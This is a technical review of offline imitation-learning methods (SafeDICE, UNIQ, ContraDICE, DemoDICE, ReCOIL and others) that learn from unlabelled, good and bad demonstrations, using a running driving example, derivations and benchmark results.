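SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE train a policy offline to avoid bad behaviour. Each uses a small set of recordings labelled as bad and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. ContraDICE also needs at least one good demonstration.

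Jang and colleagues rejected the obvious approach, which is to push the policy's occupancy measure as far as possible from that of the bad drivers while keeping it fairly close to the unlabelled data. Their objection was that the KL divergence, which would measure the distance, has no upper limit. Suppose the bad drivers never park but some of the unlabelled drivers do. A policy that parks for one second in a hundred is then infinitely far from the bad drivers, even if it drives exactly like them for the other 99.

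One example can show how the methods differ. Suppose careful drivers approaching a green light hold their speed 60% of the time, slow down 30% of the time in case the light changes, and speed up 10% of the time. Reckless drivers also hold their speed 60% of the time, but they slow down 10% of the time and speed up 30%. Half of the unlabelled recordings are of careful drivers and half are of reckless ones, so drivers in the recordings hold their speed 60% of the time, slow down 20% and speed up 20%.

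### Estimating density ratios with a classifier

All three methods need to know how much more often each situation-action pair occurs in the bad recordings than in the unlabelled ones. Counting doesn't work when positions and speeds are continuous, because no two steps are exactly alike. Researchers instead train a classifier $c(s,a)$ to guess which dataset a step came from, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^B}[\ln c(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[\ln(1-c(s,a))],$$

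where $d^B$ is the occupancy measure of the bad recordings and $d^U$ that of the unlabelled ones. Each pair contributes $d^B\ln c+d^U\ln(1-c)$, which is largest at $c=\frac{d^B}{d^B+d^U}$. Rearranging gives the density ratio:

$$\frac{d^B(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}=\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}.$$

At the green light, speeding up accounts for 30% of the reckless actions and 20% of the unlabelled ones. A perfect classifier would output 0.6, giving a ratio of $0.6/0.4=1.5$.

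In practice, classifiers are least reliable where labels are few. A large network can memorise ten bad recordings and output 0.999 for each of their steps, which implies a ratio of 999. Jang and colleagues discourage this by penalising the classifier when its output changes too steeply between similar steps.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad part

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled data as a blend in which a share $\alpha$ comes from the bad policy and the rest from a good one. If $\alpha$ were known, simple subtraction would recover the good part:

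$$d^P=\frac{d^U-\alpha d^B}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the share for speeding up is $(0.2-0.15)/0.5=0.1$, which is correct for careful drivers. The other two actions also come out right.

In practice, $\alpha$ is unknown. SafeDICE sets it to the largest value that leaves no pair with a negative frequency, which is the smallest value of $d^U/d^B$. At the green light, this is $0.2/0.3$, or about 0.67. Subtracting with this value gives 60% holding, 40% easing off and no speeding up. This estimate of $\alpha$ is too high because careful drivers sometimes speed up too, so SafeDICE also subtracts some of their behaviour.

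The mistake is small if reckless drivers often do at least one thing that careful drivers hardly ever do. The share of misplaced probability is at most $\epsilon$, the smallest value of $d^P/d^B$ over all pairs. Jang and colleagues give a slightly lower limit, $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but their proof contains a sign error. At the green light, $\epsilon$ is a third and the actual error is 0.1.

SafeDICE is sensitive to classifier errors because it relies on the smallest ratio. If the classifier wrongly gives one unlabelled step a probability close to 1 of being bad, the estimated ratio for that step, and therefore $\alpha$, is near zero. SafeDICE then subtracts almost nothing and becomes ordinary cloning of the unlabelled data.

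On a whole drive, the subtraction has a further complication. The target may be impossible to reach, because a car can't often be in the middle of a junction without often approaching it. SafeDICE therefore looks for the closest occupancy measure that some policy could produce. It gives each step the reward

$$r(s,a)=\ln\frac{d^U-\alpha d^B}{(1-\alpha)\,d^U}$$

and learns a number $\nu(s)$ for each situation, which acts as an estimate of its long-run value. The weight of a recorded step is then $\exp(r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)-1)$, where $s'$ is the next situation. Finding $\nu$ is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false solutions for the training to get stuck in.

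The last stage is behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data, using these weights. At the green light, holding speed has a relative weight of 1, easing off has 2 and speeding up has 0. On a longer drive, a harmless-looking turn can also get a low weight because it leads to a road where the bad drivers are over-represented. When Jang and colleagues removed the requirement that some policy could produce the target, results on a simulated walking robot got worse.

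SafeDICE was tested on three simulated robots with safety limits. The training data for the walking robot, which had to keep its joints below a certain speed, contained 2,000 unlabelled recordings and only ten labelled as bad. SafeDICE averaged 69 on the measure of unsafe behaviour, compared with 152 for plain cloning and 106 for DWBC, which weights each step by a classifier's output. None of SafeDICE's runs broke the limit, whereas 22% of the cloned policy's did. All three methods earned nearly the same return. The gains were smaller on the other two robots, where SafeDICE broke the limit in 34% and 24% of runs, against 48% and 38% for cloning.

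### UNIQ: maximising distance from the bad policy

Hoang and colleagues object that what SafeDICE learns to imitate may not be worth imitating, because nobody knows how good the unlabelled data is. Their method, UNIQ, makes avoidance the objective. It reverses the objective of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, putting the bad drivers in the place of the expert:

$$\min_\pi\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{d^B}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r).$$

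Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning optimises the reward and the policy against each other, whereas here both maximise the same objective. The reward is low for what the bad drivers do, and the policy is trained towards high reward. This is equivalent to maximising a distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the bad drivers', plus the policy's entropy. The penalty $\psi$ determines which distance, and a suitable choice keeps it finite. For example, if $\psi$ is half the squared reward, summed over all state-action pairs, the best reward for a pair is $d^\pi(s,a)-d^B(s,a)$. The policy then earns reward for anything it does more often than the bad drivers, whether that is easing off or parking.

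UNIQ doesn't learn the reward directly. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, from which the value of the situation is $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The reward is then whatever is left after subtracting the discounted value of the next situation, $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. The training problem becomes

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\!\left[\frac{d^B}{d^U}\,r\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]+\psi(r).$$

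The first term is the average reward of the bad drivers. There are too few bad recordings to estimate it well, so UNIQ averages over the unlabelled recordings and uses the density ratio to correct for the difference between the two sets. UNIQ's training problem is not convex, unlike SafeDICE's, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

The policy again comes from cloning the unlabelled data, with each step weighted by $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Hoang and colleagues also tried deriving the policy directly from $Q$, but its performance fluctuated much more. Offline learners often overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, and cloning keeps the policy away from those actions.

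*No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) appears to be the later version of UNIQ. It has the same authors and setting, and it also turns a maximum-entropy objective into a cooperative search over $Q$.

### The trade-off between avoidance and performance

Hoang and colleagues tested the 2024 version of UNIQ in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot travels to goals or presses buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazards or touching obstacles. The robot is either a simple "Point" or a harder-to-control "Car". The unsafe recordings came from a policy trained without a cost limit, and the safe ones from a policy trained with one. The table gives cost, then return, when half the unlabelled recordings were safe. The last column shows results for a policy cloned from the safe recordings alone, which the other methods had no way to pick out.

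| Task (cost limit) | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Safe data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal (25) | 33.0 / 26.5 | 36.3 / 26.6 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 26.0 / 25.9 |
| Car-Goal (25) | 30.5 / 28.1 | 36.4 / 29.8 | 15.4 / 21.0 | 23.6 / 26.2 |
| Point-Button (25) | 61.5 / 22.0 | 66.5 / 23.0 | 12.2 / 8.8 | 29.1 / 16.4 |
| Car-Button (50) | 101.0 / 10.1 | 116.2 / 11.8 | 35.9 / 2.3 | 56.7 / 4.4 |

Of the three avoidance methods, only UNIQ stayed under the limit on any task, and it did so on all four. It also had the lowest return on every task. On Point-Button, its cost was about a fifth of the others', but its return was 8.8, compared with 22.0 for DWBC and 23.0 for SafeDICE.

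Hoang and colleagues attribute UNIQ's low returns on the button tasks to its avoidance of unsafe actions, which leaves no high-return options. This explains only part of the result, because the safe Point-Button recordings had an average return of 15.6 at an average cost of 24.4, just under the limit. UNIQ halved that cost but gave up almost half the return. One would expect this from a method that maximises distance from the bad demonstrations, since nothing in that objective makes it stop when it reaches the good ones. UNIQ also has no setting for how much cost is acceptable, so a designer willing to accept a cost of 24 cannot specify that directly.

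The trade-off almost disappears when good and bad behaviour have similar returns. In a running task with a speed limit, the safe recordings had an average return of 2,751 and the unsafe ones about 3,010. With one labelled bad recording, UNIQ had a return of 2,755 and a cost of zero, compared with costs of 576 for SafeDICE and 823 for DWBC.

Averages can also hide dangerous runs. On Point-Goal, UNIQ's average cost was lower than DWBC's, but UNIQ's cost in the worst tenth of runs was 101, compared with 90 for DWBC.

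### Does the quality of the unlabelled data matter?

Hoang and colleagues claim that, in theory, UNIQ's training outcome does not depend on the quality of the unlabelled data. Their experiments allow a direct test of this claim, because they ran each task at three difficulty levels with different numbers of safe recordings.

The paper is inconsistent about which level has the most safe data. The main text lists 100, 400 and 1,600 safe recordings for levels 1, 2 and 3, alongside 1,600 unsafe ones. The appendix gives the opposite order, with safe-to-unsafe ratios of 1:1, 1:4 and 1:16 as difficulty increases. The results fit the appendix. On Point-Button, plain cloning has a cost of 92.9 at level 1 and 130.9 at level 3, close to the unsafe policy's own cost of 129.9. The level 3 clone must have learned almost entirely from unsafe recordings, so level 3 has the least safe data.

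With the levels in that order, UNIQ's costs are as follows.

| Safe recordings, with 1,600 unsafe | Point-Goal | Car-Goal | Point-Button | Car-Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (level 1) | 23.5 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| 400 (level 2) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 65.8 |
| 100 (level 3) | 40.6 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 144.0 |

The claim of independence does not hold in practice. The cost rises on every task, by a factor of 1.7 on Point-Goal and 4.5 on Point-Button. At level 3, UNIQ exceeds the limit on every task.

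The likely reason is the final cloning step. The density ratio corrects the average over the bad drivers, but nothing corrects for how often each action appears in the data that the policy clones. Suppose $Q$ gives braking three times the weight of accelerating. If half of the recorded drivers braked, the cloned policy brakes 75% of the time. If only 20% braked, it brakes 43% of the time. The theoretical result would hold only if every action were equally common in the recordings.

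SafeDICE does even worse when safe data is scarce. At level 3, about 94% of the unlabelled data is bad, so SafeDICE subtracts the bad part and divides the remaining 6% by 0.06. Dividing by such a small number turns an error of one percentage point in the subtraction into an error of about 17 points in the result. SafeDICE's cost on Point-Button at that level was 128.6, hardly better than plain cloning.

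### ContraDICE: combining attraction and repulsion

UNIQ has nothing specific to aim for. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang and colleagues add a small set of good demonstrations, with occupancy measure $d^G$. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^G)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^B).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a setting that the designer chooses, and no longer the share of bad data. The first term attracts the policy to the good demonstrations and the second repels it from the bad ones. Subtracting one convex function from another usually gives a function that is hard to minimise, with many false solutions. Writing out the two divergences shows why this case is different:

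$$(1-\alpha)\sum d\ln d\;-\;\sum d\,\big(\ln d^G-\alpha\ln d^B\big).$$

Both divergences contain the same convex term, $d\ln d$, so subtracting $\alpha$ times the second from the first leaves $(1-\alpha)$ times a convex function, plus a sum that is linear in $d$. The objective is therefore convex whenever $\alpha\le 1$, meaning that attraction has at least as much weight as repulsion. Hoang and colleagues point out that other divergences don't generally have this property.

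With only one situation to consider, the solution has a simple form. Let $g$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which good and bad drivers take each action. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to one, gives

$$p\propto\left(\frac{g}{b^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

When $\alpha=0.5$, this is $g^2/b$. At the green light, it is 0.6 for holding speed ($0.36/0.6$), 0.9 for easing off ($0.09/0.1$) and 0.033 for speeding up ($0.01/0.3$). Dividing each value by their total gives the probabilities in the fifth column below.

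| Action | Reckless drivers | Careful drivers ($\alpha=0$) | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Ease off | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Speed up | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The probability of speeding up falls almost to zero, as it should. But holding speed, the careful drivers' most common action, also becomes less likely because the reckless drivers did it too. They held speed exactly as often as the careful drivers did, so it was not what made them reckless. SafeDICE's subtraction leaves the probability of holding speed at 60%. Hoang and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8 in their experiments, depending on the task, and the policy at the green light changes almost completely over that range.

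Infinite distance also remains a problem despite convexity. If reckless drivers never eased off, $b$ would be zero for easing off, and the formula would give that action all the probability even if careful drivers eased off only one time in a hundred. In practice the problem is less severe because the classifier rarely outputs exactly zero.

To handle whole drives, ContraDICE trains one classifier for the good data and another for the bad data, each against the unlabelled and good recordings together. These give every recorded step a score,

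$$\Psi(s,a)=\ln\frac{d^G}{d^U}-\alpha\ln\frac{d^B}{d^U},$$

where $d^U$ now refers to the combined set. If the mix at the green light is still 60%, 20% and 20%, the scores with $\alpha=0.5$ are 0 for holding speed, 0.75 for easing off and −0.90 for speeding up. Cloning the recordings with weights $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$, which are 1, 4.5 and 0.17, gives the probabilities in the table.

Looking ahead over many steps again requires a function $Q$. The exact objective contains an exponential that can grow very large during training, so Hoang and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation. When they kept the exponential and capped its input, training no longer crashed, but performance dropped and some tasks failed. They then train the policy by cloning with weights $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favours high-value actions.

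### Results with good, bad and unlabelled data

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets built from a public benchmark, covering simulated running, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each dataset had one good demonstration and a large unlabelled set containing some expert recordings. The running tasks also had ten bad demonstrations, and the others had 25. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a reference expert.

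| Method | Labelled data it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the good demonstration | Good | 2.9 |
| DWBC, adapted to use both labels | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Cloning the unlabelled set | None | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without the bad data | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because they differ only in whether the method uses the bad data. Adding it raised the score on all 18 datasets, but five of them account for about two thirds of the total gain. On one version of a task in which a robot hand moves a ball, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On one version of a door-opening task, where the method already scored 104.7 without bad data, the score rose by 0.3.

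SafeDICE's low score is a less reliable measure of its quality, since it could not use the good demonstration and was designed for settings where even the bad recordings earn a high return. The adapted DWBC, by contrast, had access to the same data as ContraDICE and still did worse than plain cloning, so bad examples do not help without a good way to use them.

ContraDICE did not have the highest score on every dataset. On one of the two kitchen datasets, it scored 48.9, while ReCOIL, which uses unlabelled data to help match the expert, scored 50.6. This 1.7-point difference is small compared with the spread between ContraDICE's runs, which was 16.4 points.

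Bad demonstrations could also replace some good ones. ContraDICE could reach its best performance with one good demonstration and ten bad ones, but without any bad data it needed three to five good ones. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad demonstrations are worth about one good one. This makes bad demonstrations far more useful than failures were in the ten-button example, where a success carried 22 times as much information as a failure. The difference is probably because the unlabelled set already contains expert behaviour, so the bad demonstrations only have to show which recordings to ignore.

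However, these experiments labelled recordings "bad" according to where they came from. For the running tasks, the bad demonstrations came from random or half-trained policies. For half of the hand-manipulation datasets, they came from the benchmark's recordings of people, and nobody had picked out the ones with mistakes. In the SafeDICE and UNIQ experiments, they came from policies trained to ignore the cost. All of these differ consistently from the good data, so a classifier can recognise them more easily than a capable driver's occasional error.

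### Choosing among recorded actions

All three methods finish by cloning recorded steps with weights that are zero or positive. Training can therefore raise the probability of a recorded action but never directly lower it. An action loses probability only when others in the same situation have larger weights. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) makes a similar restriction explicit by setting the density ratio to zero wherever there is no data, which prevents the policy from going beyond the recordings.

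This matters most in situations that only bad drivers reach, such as when the car is already over the stop line on red and every recorded driver accelerates. SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE can make this situation less likely by giving a low weight to the earlier actions that took the car over the line. If the car crosses the line anyway, the policies they train act no better than one trained by plain cloning.

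Keeping every recording has another disadvantage. Hoang and colleagues found that on running tasks with plenty of good demonstrations, ILID, which discards recorded steps with no connection to good behaviour, could outperform the version of ContraDICE that doesn't use bad data. They suggest that errors in $Q$ sometimes give a large weight to a poor step, and that ContraDICE would benefit from similar filtering.

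Burnwal and colleagues handle the last stage differently in *OSIL*. They first train a model of cost, on the assumption that a bad recording usually has a higher total cost than an unlabelled one. The policy then clones the unlabelled data with equal weights, but is penalised for the long-run cost that the model predicts for the policy's own actions. This penalty can push the policy away from an action even if every recorded driver took it. However, the policy may then move to an action that appears in no recording, where there is no data to check the prediction.

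Burnwal and colleagues also independently tested SafeDICE on six simulated tasks, using unlabelled recordings that ranged from safe to very unsafe. In most tasks, SafeDICE performed about the same as plain cloning. A simpler method that learns to prefer unlabelled recordings to bad ones did better than SafeDICE, whereas Jang and colleagues had found that it did worse. Burnwal and colleagues blame SafeDICE's assumption that recordings fall into two distinct groups. Its sensitivity to a single overconfident classifier output could also explain its poor performance.

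OSIL was safer than all the methods it was compared with, and came close to a method that had the true rewards and costs. The comparison did not include UNIQ or ContraDICE. OSIL performed worse as the number of bad recordings fell from 50 to 5, which suggests that the cost model needs examples of most of the ways drivers can go wrong. OSIL also depends on the unlabelled drivers being good at reaching their destinations, because the policy can learn only what to avoid from the cost model.

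## How can a learner use demonstrations of unknown quality?

A learner needs something besides the recordings to sort good demonstrations from bad. Suppose 70% of the drivers in a month of dashcam files roll through a stop sign and 30% stop. Nothing in the files shows which group to copy. The learner could be given a few demonstrations known to be good, or people's estimates of how likely some of the steps are to be good. Otherwise, it has to assume something, such as that most drivers are competent or that bad drivers make different mistakes from one another.

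### Positive-unlabelled learning

With a few trusted demonstrations, a designer can train a classifier to find more like them. Some of the unlabelled data is usually good too, so the obvious approach of labelling the trusted demonstrations good and everything else bad gives some good demonstrations the wrong label.

In the green-light example from the previous section, suppose a carmaker has 100 trusted recordings of careful drivers and 1,000 unlabelled recordings. Unknown to the carmaker, 300 of the unlabelled recordings (30%) also show careful drivers. A classifier is trained to call all 1,000 bad. For each action, the table compares the classifier's output with the true share of careful drivers among the unlabelled drivers who took that action.

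| Action | Trusted | Unlabelled, careful | Unlabelled, reckless | Classifier's output | True share careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 60 | 180 | 420 | 9% | 30% |
| Ease off | 30 | 90 | 70 | 16% | 56% |
| Speed up | 10 | 30 | 210 | 4% | 12.5% |

For easing off, the classifier sees 30 examples marked good and 160 marked bad, so it outputs 30/190, or 16%. It rejects every action, although most of the unlabelled drivers who eased off were careful. It still ranks the actions correctly, and with plenty of data the designer could recover the correct density ratios by allowing for the sizes of the two sets. A large network with little trusted data can do much worse. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a network ends up giving 1 to every trusted step and 0 to every unlabelled one, so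 its outputs don't separate good unlabelled steps from bad ones.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of good and bad. If a share $\eta$ of it is good, the classifier $c$ minimises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[-\ln c]+\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[-\ln(1-c)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[-\ln(1-c)],$$

where $d^E$ is the occupancy measure of the trusted data and $d^U$ that of the unlabelled data. The middle term penalises the classifier for calling any unlabelled step good. The last term cancels the part of that penalty that falls on good steps, using the trusted data to estimate how common they are. For easing off, the trusted recordings suggest that 30% of the 300 careful drivers, or 90, would do it. Subtracting them from the 160 leaves 70 bad examples, and the classifier outputs 90/160, the correct 56%. In general the best output is $\eta d^E/d^U$.

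However, nobody has told the carmaker that $\eta$ is 0.3. If the designer guesses 0.5, the output for easing off rises to 94%.

### DWBC, DemoDICE and ReCOIL

Xu and colleagues built this correction into discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), which trains a classifier and a policy together. The classifier also receives the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. This helps when, for example, the trusted steps come from the ends of drives and the good unlabelled steps come from the beginnings. The situations look very different, but a decent policy will give high probability to good actions in both.

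The policy clones each unlabelled step with weight $1/(1-c)$, and Xu and colleagues keep $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9. A step that looks certain to be good gets a weight of 10, and one that looks certain to be bad still gets 1.1. Even if the steps were sorted perfectly, the 700 reckless recordings in the example would account for 21% of the weight on the unlabelled data. If 990 of the 1,000 were reckless, they would account for 92%, and the policy would have to rely on the trusted recordings, which are weighted separately.

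In one test, DWBC learned to control a simulated hopping robot from one trusted recording and an unlabelled set of nine expert recordings and 1,000 random ones. It scored 86.7 on the 0-to-100 scale used in the ContraDICE tests, compared with 24.2 for cloning the trusted recording and 2.3 for cloning the unlabelled set. DWBC had the highest or joint highest score on 21 of the 24 datasets that combined expert recordings with much worse ones, but it scored highest on only five of the twelve datasets where quality varied continuously. This is a concern for driving, where quality also varies continuously.

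Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, match occupancy measures instead. DemoDICE minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^E)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^U),$$

so it attracts the policy to the trusted data and, less strongly if $\alpha$ is small, to the unlabelled data. (ContraDICE, from the previous section, has a minus sign and bad data in the second term.) The extra attraction gives the policy something to go on outside the few situations that the trusted demonstrations cover. As *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out, training goes through the same stages as SafeDICE, ending in weighted cloning.

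The attraction to unlabelled data can make the policy worse. With $\alpha=1$, a DemoDICE policy at the green light would speed up 16% of the time, between the careful drivers' 10% and the 24% in the unlabelled data. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* criticises this kind of constraint as too conservative when the unlabelled data is very poor. Xu and colleagues blame this constraint for DemoDICE's results on their twelve datasets of continuously varying quality, where it never scored above 31. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy held too close to the unlabelled data should do about as well as one cloned from it, and DemoDICE did worse on all twelve. On the hopping robot, for example, it scored 1.5, while cloning scored between 16 and 35. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023)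 reports that DemoDICE and DWBC each did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data, while cloning weighted by a simple density ratio did well on both.

Density ratios have a weakness of their own. Suppose a trusted driver pulls over for an ambulance and no unlabelled driver ever does. The ratio of trusted to unlabelled data for that step is infinite, and a classifier can only guess at it. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, observe that earlier methods assume this never happens, meaning that the unlabelled data covers everything the expert does. Their method, ReCOIL, drops the assumption by adding the unlabelled data to both sides of the comparison. It tries to make

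$$\beta d^\pi+(1-\beta)d^U\quad\text{match}\quad\beta d^E+(1-\beta)d^U,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The two mixtures are equal only if the policy's occupancy measure $d^\pi$ equals the expert's, however bad the unlabelled data is.

ReCOIL learns a score for each situation and action, without needing a classifier. The score is high for the expert's steps and low for the policy's own choices in unlabelled situations. ReCOIL also keeps each step's score close to the discounted score of the next step. An unlabelled step that leads back to where the expert drives therefore scores well even if the expert never took it, which gives the policy a way to recover from mistakes. The policy then clones both datasets, with more weight on high-scoring steps.

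Sikchi and colleagues compared ReCOIL with SMODICE, a method related to DemoDICE that, unlike ReCOIL, relies on a classifier and on coverage. Each method had one trusted demonstration. Each score in the table is an average over either four simulated robots or four hand tasks, on the same scale as before.

| Unlabelled data | Cloning all of it | SMODICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running: random steps and 200 expert demonstrations | 9.9 | 103.6 | 104.3 |
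| Running: random steps and 30 expert demonstrations | 10.3 | 40.9 | 81.3 |
| Robot hand: cloned policies' and expert recordings | 10.0 | −0.3 | 90.2 |
| Robot hand: people's and expert recordings | 99.6 | −0.7 | 106.4 |

The methods performed equally well when expert recordings were plentiful, but ReCOIL did better when they were scarce. In the last row, cloning all the data without sorting it was almost as good as ReCOIL, while SMODICE was no better than random. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that classifiers overfit easily on tasks with so many moving parts. Weighting data badly can evidently be much worse than not weighting it at all.

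*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) argues that existing methods of this family still either need strict coverage or are limited by staying close to the unlabelled data.

### Confidence labels

People can judge some of the steps in a set of mixed-quality demonstrations instead of supplying trusted ones. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of learning basketball from professional games, which contain about 14 turnovers each and many smaller mistakes. Its method uses a *confidence* for each judged step, which is the probability that the step came from an optimal player. One way to get it is to show the step to several people and record the fraction who call it optimal.

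A step's confidence is the quantity in the last column of the green-light table, and it is all a learner needs. The unlabelled data has 600 actions of holding speed, 160 of easing off and 240 of speeding up. Weighting these by 0.3, 0.5625 and 0.125 gives 180, 90 and 30, which are exactly the careful drivers' counts. This works only if annotators estimate how likely each action is to have come from a careful driver. If an annotator instead rated whether each action was acceptable, and gave holding speed and easing off 1 and speeding up 0, the learner would hold speed 79% of the time and ease off 21%.

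Wu and colleagues propose two methods for data in which only some steps have confidence scores. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to distinguish the policy's steps from recorded ones. Neither method is offline, because the policy trains in a simulator, where it receives reward for steps that the classifier mistakes for recorded ones.

Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) first trains a second classifier to predict the missing confidences. A step with confidence $r$ counts as a fraction $r$ of a good example and $1-r$ of a bad one. If $\ell_+$ is the classifier's loss when the step is good and $\ell_-$ its loss when the step is bad, the step contributes

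$$r\,\ell_+ +(1-r)\,\ell_- = r(\ell_+-\ell_-)+\ell_-.$$

The last term does not contain $r$, so the unlabelled steps can help to estimate it, which makes the classifier more reliable. 2IWIL then runs GAIL, weighting each recorded step by its confidence.

Mistakes in the predicted confidences carry over into the policy, so Wu and colleagues also designed a method that skips the prediction. IC-GAIL combines the policy's steps with bad ones and trains the policy until the total resembles the whole mixed set. At the green light, it would combine 300 of the policy's approaches with 700 reckless ones, which it estimates by weighting each labelled step by $1-r$. The total can match the recordings only if the policy's 300 approaches look like the careful drivers'. When good data is rare, the policy's steps make up so little of the total that it learns very slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore set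 the policy's share to at least 0.7, which biases the result.

They tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on five simulated robots. An optimal policy and two half-trained ones each supplied a third of the data, and 20% of the steps had confidence scores. Both methods reached near-optimal performance on most of the robots and did far better than GAIL trained on all the data without weights. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL generally performed slightly better by the end. Adding random noise to the confidence scores, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, made little difference on the one robot where they tested it.

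However, Wu and colleagues simulated the annotators with a classifier trained on the demonstration data, so none of these labels came from people. Random noise is also the easiest kind of error to tolerate because it averages out, whereas people tend to share misconceptions.

Asking people for probabilities is also awkward. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) note in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that annotators may disagree about what counts as good. They describe confidence-aware imitation learning (2021) as one way to ask people for less. It estimates the confidences during training using a small number of ranked demonstrations, so people only have to judge which of a few drives were better.

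### Relying on assumptions alone

Without any labels, the simplest assumption is that good behaviour is the most common. Behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations (BCND, 2021) clones the data once, then repeatedly clones it again, weighting each demonstrated action by the probability the previous policy gave it. If 70% of drivers brake at an amber light and 30% accelerate, the second policy brakes 84% of the time and the third 93%. If accelerating were the good behaviour, this process would nearly eliminate it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, where most of the data was poor, BCND usually did worse than plain cloning.

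Wang and colleagues avoid the majority assumption by reversing the usual roles in positive-unlabelled learning. An untrained policy acts badly, so they treat its steps as a sample of the bad part of the recordings and train the policy to imitate the rest. The part it is compared with changes as the policy improves. The method assumes that bad demonstrations resemble the behaviour of a policy still in training. This seems reasonable for robot benchmarks, where half-trained policies often supply the bad data. It seems less reasonable for a skilled driver who ignores red lights, since beginners don't drive that way.

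If the recordings show who made them, a learner can estimate each person's expertise. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume a true reward with weights $\theta$ and give each demonstrator $i$ a personal bias $\epsilon_i$ and a precision $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

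where $Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}$ is the long-run value of an action under the reward as that person sees it. Suppose braking at amber is truly worth 2 more than accelerating. An unbiased driver with a precision of 1 brakes 88% of the time, and a careless one with a precision of 0.2 brakes 60% of the time. A driver in a hurry, whose bias takes 3 off the value of braking, brakes 27% of the time even with a precision of 1. Training fits all the parameters together, and each person influences the shared reward in proportion to their precision. Beliaev's earlier method, ILEED (2022), used cloning and treated everyone as a noisy expert, so it had no way to represent the driver in a hurry.

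Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, add the assumption that correct demonstrations resemble one another and incorrect ones vary. Their method, BED, gives each of $N$ demonstrations a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c\,A_i+q\,Z_i)+k\Big(mN-\sum_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $A_i$ measures how far the recorded actions are from those of a policy trained on the weighted set, and $Z_i$ measures how far the path is from the weighted average path. The designer sets $m$, the expected share of good demonstrations, and the constants $c$, $q$ and $k$. Minimizing the objective while meeting the target for the total weight gives weights near 1 to demonstrations that are consistent with each other and weights near 0 to outliers.

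To test BED on real mistakes, Sojib and Begum had 15 people with no robot experience control robot arms by tilting a phone. They replaced 20% of the demonstrations in an expert set with these people's failed attempts, and trained a policy on the data before and after filtering.

| Task | Expert data only | With 20% failures | After BED | Failures that BED missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 71% | 90% | 1 of 20 |
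| Move a can | 69% | 59% | 67% | 4 of 30 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 57% | 23% | 52% | 7 of 20 |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 14 |
| Move a spoon (real robot) | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1 of 20 |

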